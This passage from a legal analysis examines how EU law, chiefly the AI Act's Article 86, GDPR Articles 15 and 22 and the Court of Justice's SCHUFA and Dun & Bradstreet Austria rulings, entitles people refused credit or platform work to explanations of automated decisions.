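She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work and may read the file, but it doesn't have to show her the file or reconsider her loan. An equality body could also obtain the file if its work required it, but the same confidentiality rule would bind it. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that the rule may make it harder for these bodies to share important information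 with civil society organisations. They also expect people seeking redress to face a confusing range of authorities with different powers and procedures.

Outside this scheme, national rules of procedure may allow a judge to order a company to disclose documents in a lawsuit. A developer can also publish its own documentation, since Article 78 protects its secrets only from disclosure by others. SCHUFA's published points tables show that a credit scoring company may be willing to reveal a whole scoring rule.

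### Inspection on the public's behalf

The Act takes this arrangement from EU product law. A toy manufacturer, for example, tests a toy, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the box. Parents see the mark but not the file. If the authorities suspect a problem, they can demand the file, test the toy and order the company to withdraw it from sale. In *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*, the law firm Hogan Lovells likewise compares Article 11 to the rules on declarations of conformity and CE marking.

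There are good reasons to use this model for AI. Most people could not judge a neural network from its documentation, but an authority can employ people who can, and can test the system when the documents leave doubts. The authority's orders also protect people who would never have complained. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. The software company, for example, has less reason to hide the mixed-up credit files from an inspector than from its competitors.

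An inspector can usually find what makes a toy dangerous by examining the toy, because the fault lies in its design or manufacture. A loan decision, however, also depends on data about the applicant, which often come from another company. Buscemi and colleagues translate the Act's requirements into checks on a system's data, model, processes and final product. An assessor might check whether staff can override the system, whether its confidence matches its performance and whether it keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter. A loan scorecard could pass all of these checks and still misjudge an applicant because of an error in their credit file, since none of the checks involves opening that file.

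Other criticisms concern the inspectors. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler repeat the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's warning that data protection authorities could become "overwhelmed, under-resourced and inaccessible" to the people AI systems affect. Equality bodies vary widely across the EU, and some lack the tools they need.

Inspectors also have to find out that something is wrong. Developers must notify the market surveillance authority of certain risks, but Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that developers have no equivalent duty to the fundamental rights bodies, and therefore ask whether those bodies will ever use their new powers. A complaint from an affected person can alert them. Kyle Behm's father could file one because a friend had told Kyle about the "red" score. Someone who is refused without an explanation has much less to report, so authorities that rely on complaints will learn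 more if deployers explain their decisions.

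## What the GDPR entitles a person to be told

The GDPR, which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives the refused applicant the right to ask the bank about her own case, though she has no right to open the scorecard's technical file. The regulation calls the affected person the "data subject" and the organisation that decides why and how to use her data the "controller". Here the bank is the controller, so she sends her request to the bank, not the software company.

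For several years, lawyers disagreed about whether a bank could answer a request like hers with a general description of its scorecard. In February 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled much of the disagreement in a case about a mobile phone contract.

### The provisions

The judgment in that case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), quotes most of the relevant rules. In outline, they are:

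| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes her |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | When the controller obtains her data, from her or from someone else | Notice of any automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and what the processing may mean for her |
| Article 15(1), opening words, and 15(3) | Whenever she asks | Access to her personal data, and a copy |
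| Article 15(1)(h) | Whenever she asks | The same information about automated decision-making as in the notice |
| Article 22(1) and (2) | Wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No such decision, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented |
| Article 22(3) | Such decisions, where the controller relies on a contract or consent | At least a human who can intervene, a chance to give her view, and a chance to contest the decision |
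| Recital 71 | Wholly automated decisions | Those safeguards, and also an explanation of the decision |

Among these provisions, only Recital 71 uses the word "explanation". Recitals are the introductory passages in which EU legislators give their reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 71 is also ambiguous, because it mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", which could mean either the automated decision or the decision of the human who reviews it.

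The phrase about "logic" also has two possible meanings. It could refer to the rule f, or to how the rule produced one person's result, f(x). Under the first meaning, a bank could copy its answer from the developer's instructions for use.

### The dispute of 2017 to 2019

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi defended the first meaning in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They separated explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before the decision from those given afterwards. Nobody can give the reasons for a decision that has not yet happened, so an explanation in advance can only describe the system. They then examined each part of the GDPR that might contain a right to an explanation of a specific decision.

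The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation. The European Parliament had wanted the article to include one, but the final text mentions it only in Recital 71. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi inferred from this that the legislators had decided against a binding right. Kaminski's 2019 article on the right to explanation gave the recital more weight as a guide to what the safeguards require. Article 22(3) introduces its list with "at least", so the list is a minimum, and someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision will struggle to contest it. The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22(3) but weaker evidence about the meaning of "logic" in Article 15, which is a separate provision.

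The notices required by Articles 13 and 14 gave the narrow reading better support. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person has to inform her at that moment, normally before it has decided anything. Article 14 supports the reading less well, because when the data come from elsewhere, the controller may have up to a month to send the notice, which can then arrive after the decision.

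Article 15(1)(h) raised the hardest question, because a person can use it after a refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that it repeats the wording of the two notice provisions. They argued that if this wording entitles a person only to a general description in a notice, it should entitle them to no more in reply to a request. The GDPR also refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing, which suggests a forecast rather than a report of what has already happened.

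Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. They proposed to judge this by whether the information helps her exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. The same wording in the GDPR can then require different information at different times, because someone who has just been refused a loan needs to know more than someone filling in the application form. They also argued that a system's logic and its input together often explain the result. This counted against the narrow reading, which depends on separating explanations of the system from explanations of individual decisions.

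Even under the narrow reading, the applicant could have discovered the stranger's missed payments, because the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to the data in her file, whatever "logic" means. But the bank would not have had to tell her how much the missed payments had counted, or whether she would have passed without them.

### Whose decision a credit score is

The Court first had to consider who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which items it had used and how much weight it had given each. It argued that these were trade secrets, and that it only supplied information while its customers made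 the decisions.

The Court has ruled that a credit bureau that automatically calculates the probability that someone will pay itself makes an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on that figure in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with her. Richard de la Tour (2024), an Advocate General, or independent adviser to the Court, restates this ruling in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

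The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender were considered to have made a decision, the applicant could not demand information about the logic from the bureau, and the lender would owe her that information but generally not have it. The Court therefore treated the score as a decision, which placed the duty on the company that knows how the score was produced.

The ruling does not extend to every company that builds a scoring system. SCHUFA calculates the scores itself from data it holds, whereas the software company in the loan example only supplies the scorecard and the bank calculates the scores. If the bank automatically refuses everyone below 600 points, it makes the decision and has to explain the result using whatever the software company has told it.

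### A phone contract at ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, according to which she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company sued, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to give her nothing more. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score.

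The information the company had given CK also seemed untrue. According to the Vienna court that later dealt with the case, it showed that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had found that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The court therefore wanted to know how much a company must disclose for someone in CK's position to tell whether the explanation matches the decision.

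The court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases that had not been anonymised.

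This was a request for much of f, together with x and some test cases. The Court of Justice chose a different standard.

### What the controller must explain

The judges started by comparing the word "meaningful" in several of the GDPR's official languages. Some versions stress usefulness or relevance, others importance, while the English and German terms cover both intelligibility and value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both in its ruling.

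The Court reasoned that, in cases of automated decision-making, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to enable people to give their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). These rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. Reading Article 15(1)(h) together with Recital 71, the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the decision-making mechanism works and the result for the person.

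The Court accepted that Article 15(1)(h) forms a whole with the notice provisions, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued, but it did not conclude that a general description was enough. The controller has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a specific result. Such an explanation is only possible after the decision. The Court also avoided the problem of the non-binding recital by locating the right in an article that binds controllers.

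From the Court of Justice of the EU's reasoning, the controller's duties are fairly specific:

- The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used in the decision.
- The explanation must be concise, easy to find and in plain language.
- A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough by itself. Neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
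- The controller cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that the system is complicated.

The Court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that companies could provide whether or not the law required it. The Court did not make such explanations compulsory, and it gave no guidance on which differences to report. If the company told CK only that a higher income would have helped, she might never learn that her address had counted against her.

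The two assessments appeared to contradict each other. The Court said that if the company had never shown CK the profile on which the phone operator relied, she could obtain it through her right of access to her data. The company also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had communicated. The accuracy of the data in her file likewise falls under the opening words of Article 15(1), not the provision on logic.

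The judges did not give CK a general right to the comparison cases that the expert thought she needed to test the explanation. The company must describe what it actually did, but CK may have to rely on an authority or a court to find out whether the description is true.

### Answering a request with documentation

If the bank answered the applicant by sending her the scorecard's complete Annex IV file, that would not be enough, because the Court expressly found a detailed description of all the steps insufficient.

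The Court objects that such a description is neither concise nor intelligible. A bank might therefore send everyone a clear one-page summary of the four headings. This would meet the objection about length, but the applicant could not tell from it which missed payments the bank had counted or how the scorecard had produced her 490 points. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure as the controller applied it to her data, and a page that is the same for every applicant does not contain one.

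The bank could probably comply by adding a few lines to the summary that list the entries it used and give the score she would have had without the missed payments. Most of the text could still come from the documentation. For a system as simple as the visa points scale, the individual part of the reply might be just a record of the points the officials gave the applicant.

The law on this point is therefore clearer than it was in 2017. A controller that makes a wholly automated decision with significant effects can't meet its duty to explain by pointing to general documentation, however complete. National courts still have to decide how much detail each case needs. Some may accept quite brief answers, since the Court referred to "procedure and principles" and left national courts to judge whether a counterfactual is enough.

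The judgment does not entitle people to everything in the documentation either. The Court cites guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which a controller should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. A company could tell CK that her address counted against her without defending the use of addresses in credit scoring. To challenge the criterion itself, she may need the developer's reasons and test results, which Article 15 does not clearly entitle her to.

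### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. According to Richard de la Tour, the Vienna court noted that Austria's Supreme Court and most Austrian legal writers regard the algorithm used in profiling as a trade secret. Under Austrian data protection law, people also generally had no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or someone else.

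The Court of Justice rejected that general rule. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but under Recital 63 this protection should not lead to a refusal to provide all information. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, not the company, weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. It could allow all of the information, part of it, or an explanation that leaves out the sensitive details.

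The Vienna court had seen that this procedure could make it harder or even impossible for a person to contest a decision, because only the authority would see the details and she could not check them herself. CK would have to trust an official to notice that the explanation did not match the assessment. An authority can, however, compare the explanation with the formula and with other people's scores, which a company would hardly be willing to give to every customer who asks.

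The conflict is also smaller than Dun & Bradstreet suggested, because the Court does not require the company to hand over the formula. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have scored 610 without the missed payments, it reveals the formula's output for one other set of inputs. A competitor would need a great many such answers to reconstruct a complicated model, though a simple scorecard would be easier to reconstruct.

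A data protection authority handling a disputed access request examines the secret information to decide what the applicant may learn, which is not why a market surveillance authority reads a technical file under the AI Act.

### Where the right stops

The right that the Court described depends on Article 22, and many decisions fall outside that article. If a bank employee considers the score along with other evidence in the applicant's file and is free to approve the loan, the decision is not wholly automated. Under the authorities' guidelines, a token review is not enough, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. After *SCHUFA Holding*, a lender that almost always follows a bureau's score cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign the letter, since the score may itself be the decision. It remains uncertain how heavily a lender must rely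 on a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

The applicant can't easily tell which kind of decision she received. She is entitled to know whether automated decision-making took place, but unlike the bank, she doesn't know how its staff use the scores. A bank that wants to avoid explaining its decisions may exaggerate how much its employees deliberate.

When a human makes the decision, the person affected can still obtain her data under the opening words of Article 15(1), but she may not be entitled to an explanation of how the data affected the result. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation for some of these decisions.

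The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court treated CK's case as falling under Article 22 without discussing whether the loss of a €10 phone contract was significant enough. Companies will probably continue to dispute this condition for smaller matters, such as a personalised price or a refusal to let someone pay by invoice.

Article 23 of the GDPR allows member states to restrict the right of access by law to protect, among other things, the rights of others. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. Austria's general exclusion failed because it decided every conflict the same way, but a narrower exception could be lawful. Where a national law authorises the automated decision, as it might for taxes or benefits, Article 22(3) doesn't apply, and that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

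CK's case also shows how slow enforcement can be. She won a final court decision in October 2019, but the City Council of Vienna refused to enforce it on the ground that the company had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision. She went back to court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court of Justice suspended the case for more than a year while it dealt with *SCHUFA Holding*, and answered in February 2025. The case then returned to Vienna, more than five years after she had won, for a judge to determine what the company had to tell her.

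### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package's changes to the AI Act have become law, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation, so the current Articles 15 and 22 continue to apply as the Court has interpreted them.

The Commission wanted to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to wholly automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises this as a departure from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions would still be a contract, a law or explicit consent, but a controller could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

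The Council, which represents the member states, was more cautious. Its first draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. By June, the Council's amendments covered the article again. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, appears to keep the existing wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It also appears to accept the Commission's point that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. The draft keeps the safeguards that let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

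If the test of necessity were looser, lenders that now involve an employee because they doubt that full automation is lawful might stop doing so. More applicants would then lose a human decision-maker, but more would also have the right to an explanation that the Court found in Article 15(1)(h).

The June draft does not change the wording of Article 15. The greater risk to access requests comes from Article 12(5), which allows controllers to charge for excessive requests or refuse them. The Commission proposed extending this to requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also proposed letting controllers refuse a request if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was excessive.

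Much would depend on what counts as abuse. In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted his dental records to pursue a claim over his treatment was entitled to a free first copy, even though his motive had nothing to do with data protection. A rejected applicant who wants her file to sue a bank or an employer is in a similar position. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

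Some member states supported a lower burden of proof for controllers. In a note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), the presidency, which chairs the Council's negotiations, objected that this would affect people's ability to exercise their rights and did not match recent judgments of the Court of Justice. The draft of 22 June appears to require the controller to show that the person making the request had an abusive intention. Its examples include making a request to provoke a refusal and then demanding compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. It also appears to include requests intended to harm court proceedings, a phrase that companies could try to use against applicants who are gathering evidence.

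The advance notices would change less. The June draft would exempt some small, low-risk organisations, such as a craftsman dealing with clients, from parts of the duty to inform people when collecting their data. The exemption would not cover organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22.

The Council of the EU agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position's wording may differ from the June draft. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, member states agreed to keep the current definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

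The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Its negotiators presented a first draft in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). According to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, the draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the measures meant to ease compliance. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating the final text with the Council.

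## The AI Act's right to explanation and newer sector laws

Suppose a loan officer reads the applicant's score of 490, reviews the rest of her file and refuses the loan. If the officer was really free to approve it, the decision was not wholly automated, and the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act gives her another claim against the bank. The article has only three short paragraphs, so a lot depends on how courts interpret individual phrases.

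### Who may ask, and about which decisions

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the current text, gives a right to explanation to "any affected person subject to a decision" that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The person requests the explanation from the deployer, so a loan applicant would write to the bank, not the software company. The right applies even if the system did not use the person's personal data. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (Research Institute, 2025), a manual for businesses that a Viennese institute wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry, adds that a company might also qualify, because the wording does not limit the right to human beings.

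Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output, which can include a loan officer's decision. According to the manual, a human may take the decision, but the output must be relevant to it and not merely incidental. How much the output must matter is less clear, because Recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, while Article 86 does not use that word. A loan officer who gave the system's score a third of the weight has arguably decided on the basis of the score, but not mainly on it.

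The system must also appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. High-risk systems inside regulated products are on a different list, so a patient normally can't use Article 86 to ask why the software in a medical device advised against a treatment.

Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. The article does not include a reason for this. Most of these systems run a network and do not assess individuals, so there would seldom be a personal decision to explain. But if software is used to decide which district loses heating in a shortage, the households there cannot use Article 86 to request an explanation.

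A developer can also take a system out of the high-risk category by concluding that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, calls this a serious weakness because the affected person can lose her right through the developer's classification. This doesn't affect the loan applicant, because the exception doesn't cover credit scorecards.

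Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person's own view therefore counts, and the Research Institute advises people to explain in their request how the decision affects them. It says it is contentious whether purely financial losses count, and a bank might argue that a refused loan is only a financial loss. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's consumer groups, offers a possible answer in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which is that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes consumer protection.

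### What the bank must explain

The bank must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The bank could write most of its answer about the system's role once and use it for every applicant. The scorecard gives each applicant a score, an officer reads it beside the application, and the officer may approve someone who scores below 600. The Research Institute would also have the bank give two details that a template can't supply, namely whether the officer used that freedom in her case and whether the system contributed a little, a fair amount or a great deal to the result.

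The manual lists as main elements the criteria that mattered most, how much each counted, the data about the applicant, a rough account of how the system works and the most important consequences for her. It does not call for the bank to disclose code. On this reading, she would learn that missed payments lowered her score by 120 points and see the payments the bank had on file.

Article 86 itself mentions none of these items, but its words "the decision taken" refer to one decision. That is a reason against letting a bank claim that the main elements of every decision are the same four headings and send her a page from the developer's instructions, since the same page would describe the neighbour's approval equally well. However, the article doesn't clearly require a counterfactual, and it doesn't require the bank to defend the rule. Górski argues for a broad reading of "explanation" because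 automated explanation methods are inadequate for credit scoring, and thinks AI systems should justify their results.

The article sets no deadline, format or fee either. The Research Institute recommends that companies follow the GDPR's rules and answer free of charge, normally within a month.

### Where the GDPR already gives a right

Under Article 86(3), the right to explanation applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR is the most obvious law that might already do so, but the two rights differ in several ways.

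| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Wholly automated, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Also human decisions that rely on a system's output |
| Systems | Any that decide using personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Who explains | The controller | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
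| Time to answer | Normally one month | Not specified |

AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 overlaps substantially with the GDPR and matters only where the GDPR leaves a gap. But that gap includes many decisions by public bodies, such as fraud checks in which software selects people for an official to investigate. *Déjà vu?* (2025), a comparison of the two laws in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, finds that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection despite their similarities. The Research Institute thinks only the Court of Justice can settle how the rights fit together. Until then, the institute advises companies to answer under both rights if a request doesn't specify one.

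The words "to the extent" suggest that each right can cover a different part of the same case. Suppose a credit bureau calculates a score and a lender's employee relies heavily on it in refusing a loan. After the *SCHUFA Holding* judgment, the bureau may owe the applicant a GDPR explanation of the score. The lender could still owe her an explanation of how its employee used the score, which the bureau doesn't know.

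Enforcement looks weaker under the AI Act. The Research Institute notes that the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 86, whereas a deployer that fails to tell people it is using a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. However, the 2026 amending regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, which include deployers. Whether a bank is penalised for refusing an explanation may therefore depend on national law. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

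### Documentation was the original plan

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, contained no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce the number of wrong or biased decisions. If a system still violated someone's rights, the transparency and traceability requirements would help that person obtain redress under existing law. Authorities and courts would have the records they needed, so the person would not need a separate right to an explanation.

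This was the argument for substitution in legislative form, and the final Act did not adopt it. Legislators added Article 86 late in the drafting, after BEUC and others had campaigned for it. They kept the technical file, the logs and the instructions for use, but also required an explanation of decisions made with many of the same systems. If the file had already given the affected person what she needed, Article 86 would have been largely unnecessary. By adding it, legislators conceded that a person can be refused by a well-documented system and still not know the reasons.

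Adding a right to explanation to the AI Act was a political judgement and is not evidence that explanations work. Legislators sometimes add a right because they give up little by doing so. They also granted this one only for decisions with serious adverse effects. Someone who gets her loan at a slightly higher rate, or loses her heating, may have to rely on the developer's documentation and the authorities who read it.

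### A right without any systems to apply to

Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when high-risk systems are involved, has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, and the 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Section 1 of that chapter contains Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk and does not apply to the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The right therefore took effect before the rule that determines which of those systems are high-risk.

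The European Commission addressed this problem in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to member states in December 2025. It said that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Article 86 may already apply, but it has no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to it. The Commission was discussing its own proposal, which had a flexible start that the final text replaced with fixed dates. However, the final text postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still applies.

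An applicant could argue the opposite. Article 86 refers to a system "listed in Annex III", and that list already includes credit scoring. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission published draft classification guidelines in May 2026, so a bank could already work out which category its scorecard falls into. The official reasons for the delay are late standards and late national authorities. These don't fit Article 86 well, because a bank can tell someone which missed payments it counted without either.

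The text of the amendments supports the Commission's position. The legislators exempted only one paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, the one on guidelines. They could also have exempted the classification rule for the purposes of Article 86 if they had wanted the right to apply sooner. Article 111(2) leads to the same result. It exempts operators of systems already on the market from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III, and a bank using a scorecard in December 2026 is such an operator. The applicant would probably lose if she relied on Article 86 today.

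Article 111(2), which exempts certain older systems, could also deny some applicants the right to an explanation after December 2027. If the bank's scorecard was on sale before then and its design stays the same, the exemption appears to cover the bank's duty to explain as well as the developer's duty to write a technical file. Applicants at two banks could have different rights because one bank bought an older product. The GDPR has no comparable exemption for old systems.

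### The first cases

Sofia's district court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 more than once. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the first case, C-806/24, arose when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of its charges fell under Article 86.

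The Bulgarian court referred 17 questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). It asked whether a consumer may learn which elements and parameters produced an invoice, and whether Article 86 lets a judge demand the source code and "black box data". These requests go well beyond the main elements of a decision. Article 86 may not even apply, because phone billing is not among the uses in Annex III and software that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be AI.

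The same court made another reference in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible in December because the Bulgarian judges had not adequately explained why they needed an answer, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

C-245/25 is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and sets out its ten questions, one of which is whether Article 86 requires the expert to explain the algorithm in full, including elementary calculations. In EU Law Radar's view, courts could hardly use proprietary software if the answer is yes, but a software licence would determine how much anyone can explain if it is no. The choice may be less stark, because Article 86 requires an explanation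 of only the main elements, and the Court has already required explanations under the GDPR without requiring formulas.

In that case, the Sofia court also asks two questions about timing: whether it may seek a ruling on provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems beyond timing. The Court may well dispose of both cases without saying what a proper explanation contains.

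### Hopes and doubts

BEUC has the highest hopes for the right. It argues that the Court's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to Article 86, because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and both aim to help people exercise other rights. It wants official guidelines that tell deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. It also wants any deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. Consumers could then use what they had learned in a formal complaint to the market surveillance authority.

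For that purpose, BEUC wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight. That is a lot to require under Article 86, because the bank knows only some of this first-hand. It knows how its staff supervised the scorecard, but the developer chose the training data and did the testing, and those details are in the technical file. The bank could pass on only what the developer had told it. BEUC is in effect asking for an explanation of the decision together with part of the documentation.

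When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they added the general duties of deployers to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidance, but they did not add Article 86. The Commission could still issue guidance on that article voluntarily.

Others expect less of the article. Dirutigliano and Baldini find structural weaknesses in its enforceability and accountability, and propose adapting explanations to the context in which a deployer uses the system. MediaLaws' *The AI Act’s Right to Explanation* finds the current wording inadequate and calls for an integrated remedy. AlgoSoc suspects that an affected person might do better to ask a national court for the technical documentation, logs and instructions for use.

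AlgoSoc's suggestion would give her much more information about the scorecard, but only the logs might contain her own data, and the bank may delete them after six months. She would also have to go to court. AlgoSoc ends by defending Article 86 because it lets her ask the decision-maker directly instead.

### Loans under the Consumer Credit Directive

For the loan applicant, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) may matter more than either the GDPR or the AI Act. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18 applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer took the final decision, and whether or not the AI Act classifies the scorecard as high-risk.

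The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. If the lender turns her down, it must tell her if it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

Under Article 19, a lender that refuses someone because of what it found in a credit database must tell them the result of the search, the database it used and the categories of data it took into account. The applicant with a stranger's missed payments in her file would learn where the mistake came from. She could then use her GDPR rights to obtain the entries from whoever runs the database and have them corrected.

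The directive required member states to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and to apply them from 20 November 2026, more than a year before anyone is likely to benefit from Article 86. But a directive creates rights against a private bank only through national law, so an applicant whose country is late generally cannot rely on it against her lender. Where the national law is in place, Article 86 may add little for ordinary consumer loans because of its third paragraph, though it would remain more useful for mortgages.

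### Couriers and drivers under the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. As with consumer credit, a worker's legal position against a private platform depends on whether her country has done so.

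Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to give workers, their representatives and, on request, authorities general information about the platforms' automated decision-making, including the main parameters and their relative importance. This information resembles the developer's documentation under the AI Act, except that workers receive some of it.

Article 11 adds a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. The platform must provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. If it restricts or closes a worker's account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, without waiting for her to ask. She can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

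A courier might know from the general information that late deliveries count heavily against her. If the platform suspends her account for being late too often, the written reasons should help her find out which deliveries it counted as late. She may remember that the restaurant handed over the food forty minutes late for one of them, and the contact person can check that against the platform's records.

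## Whether individual explanations are accurate and useful

The written reasons a platform sends a suspended courier can be wrong even when they arrive on time. The case for relying on documentation instead starts from this weakness, since people would lose little by giving up explanations of individual decisions if those explanations were often false, or true but useless.

How likely an explanation is to be wrong depends on how the organisation produces it. A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a bank can read the reasons for a decision directly from the points. With a neural network, the bank has to rely on another program's estimate of how much each factor mattered. A language model can write a fluent letter giving reasons for the decision, whether or not those reasons affected it.

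### Searching for a counterfactual

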